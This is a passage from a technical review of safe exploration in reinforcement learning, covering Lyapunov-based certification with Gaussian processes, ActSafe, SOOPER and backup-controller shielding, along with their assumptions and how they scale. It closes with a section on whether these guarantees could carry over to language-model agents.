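3. **Measurement.** It considers every pair of a state in the region and an action whose worst-case next state is also in the region. Among these pairs, it tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the GP, which narrows the error bars and may let more states pass in the next round.

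In step 3, the learner can try actions that the policy would not choose. An action may even move the pendulum away from upright, as long as the policy can bring it back from the resulting state. Few actions meet this condition near the edge of the region, but further inside almost any action may.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that the learner cannot simply "sample" a state and an action in step 3, because it first has to get to the state, possibly through a planned series of moves. The 2016 paper had acknowledged this. It assumes a method that can drive the system to any chosen state without leaving the region, and notes that in practice the choice must be restricted to states the system can safely reach.

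Always measuring where uncertainty is largest can also waste measurements. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) point out that such methods learn about the whole safe set even when the task needs only a small part of it. In their alternative, an ordinary optimiser suggests an option, and the method collects only the safety data needed to decide on it. This took far fewer measurements in their experiments on bandit problems and finite state spaces. They expected the 2017 analysis to benefit from the same idea.

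### What the theorem assumes and promises

The safety theorem needs the following:

- The system is deterministic, and the controller observes its full state.
- The user knows Lipschitz constants for the physical model, its error, the policies and v.
- The confidence bound on the next state is calibrated.
- A starting policy is safe in some known set around the goal.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy, and no measurement takes the system out of it. The proof holds for any way of choosing measurements from the permitted pairs, so choosing them badly would slow learning but would not weaken the guarantee.

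Another theorem shows that, after a finite number of measurements, the certified set contains everything that a learner with accuracy ε could have certified from the same start. This holds if the error g has an RKHS norm below a known limit and the multiplier follows the later of the two formulas in the first section. The number of measurements required has the same form as in SafeOpt's theorem, so it can be enormous. One reviewer thought this theorem critically important but found it hard to match to the paper's description, and lowered their recommendation to a plain "accept" for lack of clarity.

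The growth result also assumes that step 1 finds the best policy among all those allowed. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because training may produce a mediocre policy. The practical version of the algorithm therefore lacks the growth guarantee. It could keep the safety guarantee, because step 2 checks whatever policy the training produces.

### Fifty measurements in simulation

The experiment used a simulated pendulum with limited torque, so that beyond a certain angle it was bound to fall. As in 2016, the physical model had too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Berkenkamp and colleagues started from the policy that was optimal for the physical model. It applied too little torque, kept the pendulum upright only from a small range of states, and performed poorly.

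Over the course of 50 measurements, the certified region grew well beyond this starting range and stayed inside the true region of attraction, which could be checked because the pendulum was simulated. The final policy controlled the pendulum much better than the first one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

The theorem did not cover this run, however, because the multiplier was again a constant 2. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, this gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, not for all states jointly. A region of attraction requires v to fall at every state in the region, and one wrongly certified state may be enough to let the system escape. Errors at neighbouring states tend to occur together, so multiplying the 5 per cent risk at one state by the number of grid points would not give the joint risk. The paper gives no figure for the joint risk, and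 SafeOpt's failures with the same constant are a reason not to assume that it is small.

### What an engineer would have to supply

In the reviews published by the conference, all three reviewers of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper remarked that the test was simple. One called the pendulum a toy domain and did not recommend acceptance. Another suspected that the running time could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions and wanted this stated in the paper. These criticisms are fair, because the pendulum's state consists of only two numbers, an angle and a speed.

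Besides large systems, the assumptions exclude systems with random disturbances or sudden dangers. A gust of wind or a slipping gear makes the next state partly random, and near the goal even a small push can raise v. One reviewer gave the example of a machine that is safe unless someone presses a certain button. A Lipschitz constant that allowed for such a sudden danger would have to be so large that hardly any state would pass the safety test. The same reviewer noted that using the cost as v equates low cost with low risk. This describes a task like racing badly, because the fastest line runs close to the barrier.

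The choice of v also limits how large the certified region can grow. The region always has the shape of a level set of v, so a quadratic v can only produce ellipses. If the true region of attraction is long and bent, even the largest ellipse inside it leaves out much of it. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, therefore made v a neural network. They built the network so that v is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere for any setting of its weights, so training can change the shape of v without losing these properties. Training starts from a certified region and simulates the motion from states just outside it. States that return to the region are labelled safe, and training adjusts v to include them. Some states may not return, so this step needs a simulator or a learned model and would be reckless on a real machine. The paper again demonstrated the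 method on a simulated pendulum.

The requirement for a safe starting policy is easier to defend. In the doctoral thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) complains that methods with a known backup strategy at every state often "solve the problem by assumption". The 2017 algorithm needs such a strategy only near the goal and learns the rest from data. For a pendulum, a textbook controller is enough. The thesis covers unknown environments but not badly specified objectives, which may lead a system to behave harmfully even if its model of the world is perfect. A certified region guarantees a return to the goal state, so its value depends on how well that state was chosen.

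The calibrated bound is the hardest item to supply. Berkenkamp and colleagues stress that it need not come from a GP, since the one-step test would work the same way with a neural network that produced a prediction and an error bar. They need the GP assumptions only to prove that exploration makes progress. But a user of another kind of model would have to replace the GP theorems with some other proof that the error bars hold at every state the system might visit, including those it has not yet visited.

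## Larger systems: robots, camera input and language-model agents

A pendulum's state has two numbers, while a quadrotor's has twelve, which describe its position, its orientation and how fast both change. With 100 grid points per axis, the one-step test has to check 10⁴ points for the pendulum and 10²⁴ for the quadrotor. A computer checking a billion points per second would take ten microseconds for the pendulum and about 30 million years for the quadrotor.

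Information gain also rises with dimension. For the squared-exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues proved that after T measurements it is at most a constant times (ln T)^(d+1), where d counts the inputs, including actions. This limit is useful only once it falls below the trivial limit of 2.31 per measurement, at the noise variance of 0.01 used earlier. Ignoring the constant, that takes about 1,000 measurements for a pendulum with one motor (d = 3) and about 10³¹ for a quadrotor with four rotors (d = 16). Until then, the limit is consistent with every new measurement being as informative as the first, which would mean that the earlier ones had revealed almost nothing about the rest of the space.

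The time needed for exact GP computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. This is true for any input dimension, but larger systems need more measurements. If 1,000 measurements take a hundredth of a second, two million take two and a half years. Most practical problems are much smaller. In the review by Stenger and colleagues, the vast majority of the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten parameters.

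### Cheaper searches and cheaper models

One way to avoid the grid is to search along one line at a time. Kirschner and colleagues proposed such a method, DescentLineBO, in 2019. As Stenger and colleagues describe it, DescentLineBO estimates a promising direction from the slope of the function and then runs a full Bayesian optimisation along that line. A line needs 100 points however many dimensions the problem has. But the search may stop at a local optimum, and it suits tuning better than certifying a region of attraction, which also contains states off the line.

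In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) present a fast GP approximation with an error bound that holds at all inputs at once. They report that earlier fast approximations had no such bound. Their method replaces the kernel with a fixed set of M sine and cosine waves, so the computation grows with the cube of M instead of the cube of the number of measurements. The bound still requires a limit on the RKHS norm, and it adds two terms to the usual bound to cover the part of the function that the chosen waves cannot represent.

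On a simulated pendulum, the method explored about as well as an exact GP and ran faster on large data sets. The test used a norm estimated beforehand from noise-free samples of the model error, which a user with a real machine would not have. High-dimensional problems also remain difficult, because the number of waves grows with the number of inputs. Keeping every wave within a radius of five grid steps in frequency takes about 500 waves for three inputs and tens of billions for sixteen.

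### Backup controllers and sampled models

A learner can also avoid the grid by checking only the path directly ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is known to work. Before each action, a GP predicts the states that would follow if the system took the action and then switched to the backup. The system takes the action only if the predicted states, including their error bars, stay safe and end inside the known set. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

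The proof assumes a calibrated GP and treats each predicted distribution as normal, although the true distribution may not be. It adds up the risk of each step, so a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees a 90 per cent probability of safety over 1,000 steps. Goodall reports no violations at the end of training on ten simulated tasks, but some occurred early on, before the GP was well calibrated. The implementation also uses a sparse GP, an approximation for which Jagdt and colleagues found no uniform bound.

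The largest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables. The backup controller overrode the learned policy at every step and collected the full reward for keeping the robot upright. Goodall attributes the constant overrides to the backup controller and the small set of states in which it provably works, and calls finding larger sets for such systems an open problem.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw complete candidate models of the system from the GP and accept a policy only if it is safe in all of them, with some margin. The proof needs enough samples for at least one to lie close to the true system everywhere. A sufficient number is

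M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

where d is now the number of state variables, B limits the norm, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. Even with φ set to 0, its most favourable value, B = 3 and δ = 0.01 give about 37,000 samples for the pendulum and 10²⁴ for the quadrotor. The sampling therefore runs into the same number as the grid.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples can be large but report that far fewer are enough in practice. With GPs, their method stayed within its safety limit on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart-pole (a rod balanced on a moving cart). They also drove a remote-controlled race car around tyres, using 45 numbers as input and an ensemble of neural networks in place of the GP. After initial training on recorded drives, the car stayed within its limit in all three runs.

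### ActSafe

ActSafe and SOOPER go furthest towards large systems. Both use a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step brings a reward and a cost. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost per episode stays within a budget. For example, if each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 5, a policy that averages five collisions per episode counts as safe.

Goodall considers such constraints unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses, because they hold only on average. A small budget partly addresses this objection, since if a catastrophe counts as 1 towards a budget of 0.001, its probability in any episode is at most 0.001. But a modest number of trials could not confirm that such a budget is met. Even 128 episodes without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

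In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a GP learns how the system moves, and its error bars define a set of plausible models. The algorithm allows a policy only if its expected cost is within budget under the worst plausible model. Among the allowed policies, it picks the one that could, under some plausible model, pass through the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and pursues reward, which the practical version estimates with the most favourable plausible model.

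The proof assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm, Gaussian noise, Lipschitz constants and at least one safe policy to start from. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode satisfies the constraint and the final policy is nearly the best one the learner can safely reach. The required number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64, and by more once the rise in information gain is included.

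For camera input, As and colleagues replaced the GP with several neural networks trained on the same data and used their disagreement as the error bar. The set of plausible models then contains only these networks, and the real system is almost certainly not among them. They argue that a network with random initial weights cannot ensure safety without prior knowledge. They therefore let the learner collect data for 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of the total, with no penalty for unsafe actions, as might happen under supervision.

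### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unrestricted warm-up with a cautious policy trained on a simulator or on recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act until the budget is at risk. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the action goes ahead when the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 5.

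The new policy trains inside the learned model, where it receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, and the new policy then receives the reward that the cautious policy could still be expected to earn in the worst case. The new policy therefore learns to avoid interventions whenever it can earn more without them. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER has no separate exploration phase, and its theorem also bounds how much reward is lost during learning. This bound is useful only if γ^3.5 grows more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes, which is another condition that can fail in high dimensions.

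The safety theorem again assumes a limited RKHS norm and a calibrated model. It also requires the cautious policy to cost no more than the best safe policy from every state, including states it would never enter by itself. The pessimistic estimate adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step, with

λ = C · g/(1 − g) · (1 + √d) · β/σ

where C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's maximum value, g is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later steps, and d is the number of state variables. With C = 1, g = 0.99, d = 12, β = 3 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 13,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 13 to the cost of a step whose real cost is at most 1. With such a penalty, the cautious policy would hardly ever give up control. In a cart-pole experiment Wendl and colleagues instead tried several values of λ, and found that higher ones kept the cost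 within budget more consistently while lower ones earned more reward.

| Test | Model of the system | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | GP | No cost in ten episodes |
| ActSafe, simulated robot with camera | Neural ensemble, after the warm-up | Far fewer violations than rival methods, but not zero |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid | Neural ensemble | Average cost within budget in all five |
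| SOOPER, simulated cart-pole with camera | Neural ensemble, fed by a trained image encoder | Average cost within budget |
| SOOPER, real race car | Neural ensemble | Average cost within budget over five runs |

On the race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy. The reported costs are averages, so they do not show how often the car hit a tyre.

### Are the neural error bars calibrated?

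Calibration follows from a theorem for GPs if the user knows the norm, but it is an assumption for the neural networks in the larger experiments. As and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues point to recalibration methods, which adjust a model's error bars after training until they match its observed errors. Wendl and colleagues also say that they found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but their supporting experiments measure reward and cost, and they do not report how often the true next state lay inside the error bars.

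They argue that the algorithm works even when its assumptions fail. They added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum action, which the theorem does not cover and which were absent from the cautious policy's training. The average cost stayed within budget on all five simulated tasks. In ActSafe's GP experiments, a version that ignored the error bars was unsafe, so pessimism does help. But Vignola and colleagues write that the original guarantees no longer hold once methods such as ActSafe take practical shortcuts. Two of them also co-wrote ActSafe, so this is hard to dismiss as criticism from a rival group.

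A GP's error bars can be badly wrong even on a small system. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a simulated system with two state variables. With a squared-exponential kernel, intervals that should have contained 95 per cent of the test points contained 34 per cent. A kernel for rougher functions reached 74.5 per cent, and only a kernel that matched the true equation reached 100 per cent. A sparse GP with 20 reference points covered 5 per cent on this system but about 94 per cent on a simulated set of three water tanks.

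In the exploration run on the small system, coverage was 37 per cent for the first three of twelve rounds, yet the system never broke a constraint. A run without violations is therefore poor evidence that the error bars are calibrated. Tonini and colleagues recommend widening the error bars until they cover 95 per cent of held-out data. Widening them is worth doing, but it corrects coverage only on average, and only for states that resemble the data.

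### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Wendl and colleagues connect their work to AI safety, citing Amodei and colleagues (2016) on safe exploration and Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) on catastrophic outcomes, but run experiments only on control tasks. None of the methods above has been tested on a language-model agent, so we can only infer whether their assumptions would hold there.

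A safe starting behaviour seems the easiest to supply, since an agent could begin by only reading files or by asking a person before every change. For SOOPER's theorem to hold, the fallback must also be safe from every state the agent reaches. Stopping before a database migration begins is harmless, for example, but stopping halfway through may leave the data unusable.

Safety is harder to measure for a language-model agent than for a robot. A sensor can detect a collision, but the harm from a misleading message may appear months later or go unnoticed. A second language model could score each action, but the theorems assume that measurement errors average out to zero. If that model always misses the same kind of harm, more scores only reduce the GP's uncertainty around the wrong value. Disagreement among several scoring models could signal uncertainty, as it does in an ensemble of networks,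 unless they all miss the same kind of harm.

Every method here also needs a distance between actions, so that the result of one action helps predict the results of similar ones. This distance is hard to define for text. For example, one extra space in a deletion command can change its target from a single folder to the whole disk. An encoder could turn commands into vectors, as SOOPER's does with images, but a safety guarantee would then need a limit on how fast harm can change between neighbouring vectors. The vectors would also typically have hundreds of dimensions or more, which brings back the problem of information gain.

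The theorems assume that a system's rules stay fixed, but a language-model agent works with software that changes and people who react to what it does. Stenger and colleagues describe two approaches for slowly changing systems, one that builds assumptions about the change into the GP and one that discards old data. Neither protects much against someone who deliberately looks for the agent's weak points.

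Recovery is the one thing that can be easier in software than in robotics. ActSafe and SOOPER both reset the system after each episode, which Vignola and colleagues call difficult on real machines. A virtual machine can return to a saved copy in seconds. This works only while the agent's actions affect nothing outside the virtual machine, since restoring it can't undo a password leak or a completed payment.

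The best argument for extending the bounds is that Goodall's method separates the safety check from the policy. The check makes no assumptions about how the policy works, so a language model could replace the policy. If the language model only proposed values for a few controller settings, SafeOpt or LoSBO could accept or reject each proposal as they do now, under the same assumptions. Stenger and colleagues discuss a related approach, using a language model to guide a Bayesian optimiser with documentation and expert advice, and say that its safety and reliability remain open questions.

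The case against GP-based safe exploration is much stronger for an agent that can run any command or write to anyone. More computing power would help with the grid and exact GP computation, but it would not provide a trustworthy measure of harm or a distance under which similar commands have similar effects. Without these, there is no basis for choosing a kernel or bounding a norm, and any computed error bar would not be a guarantee.
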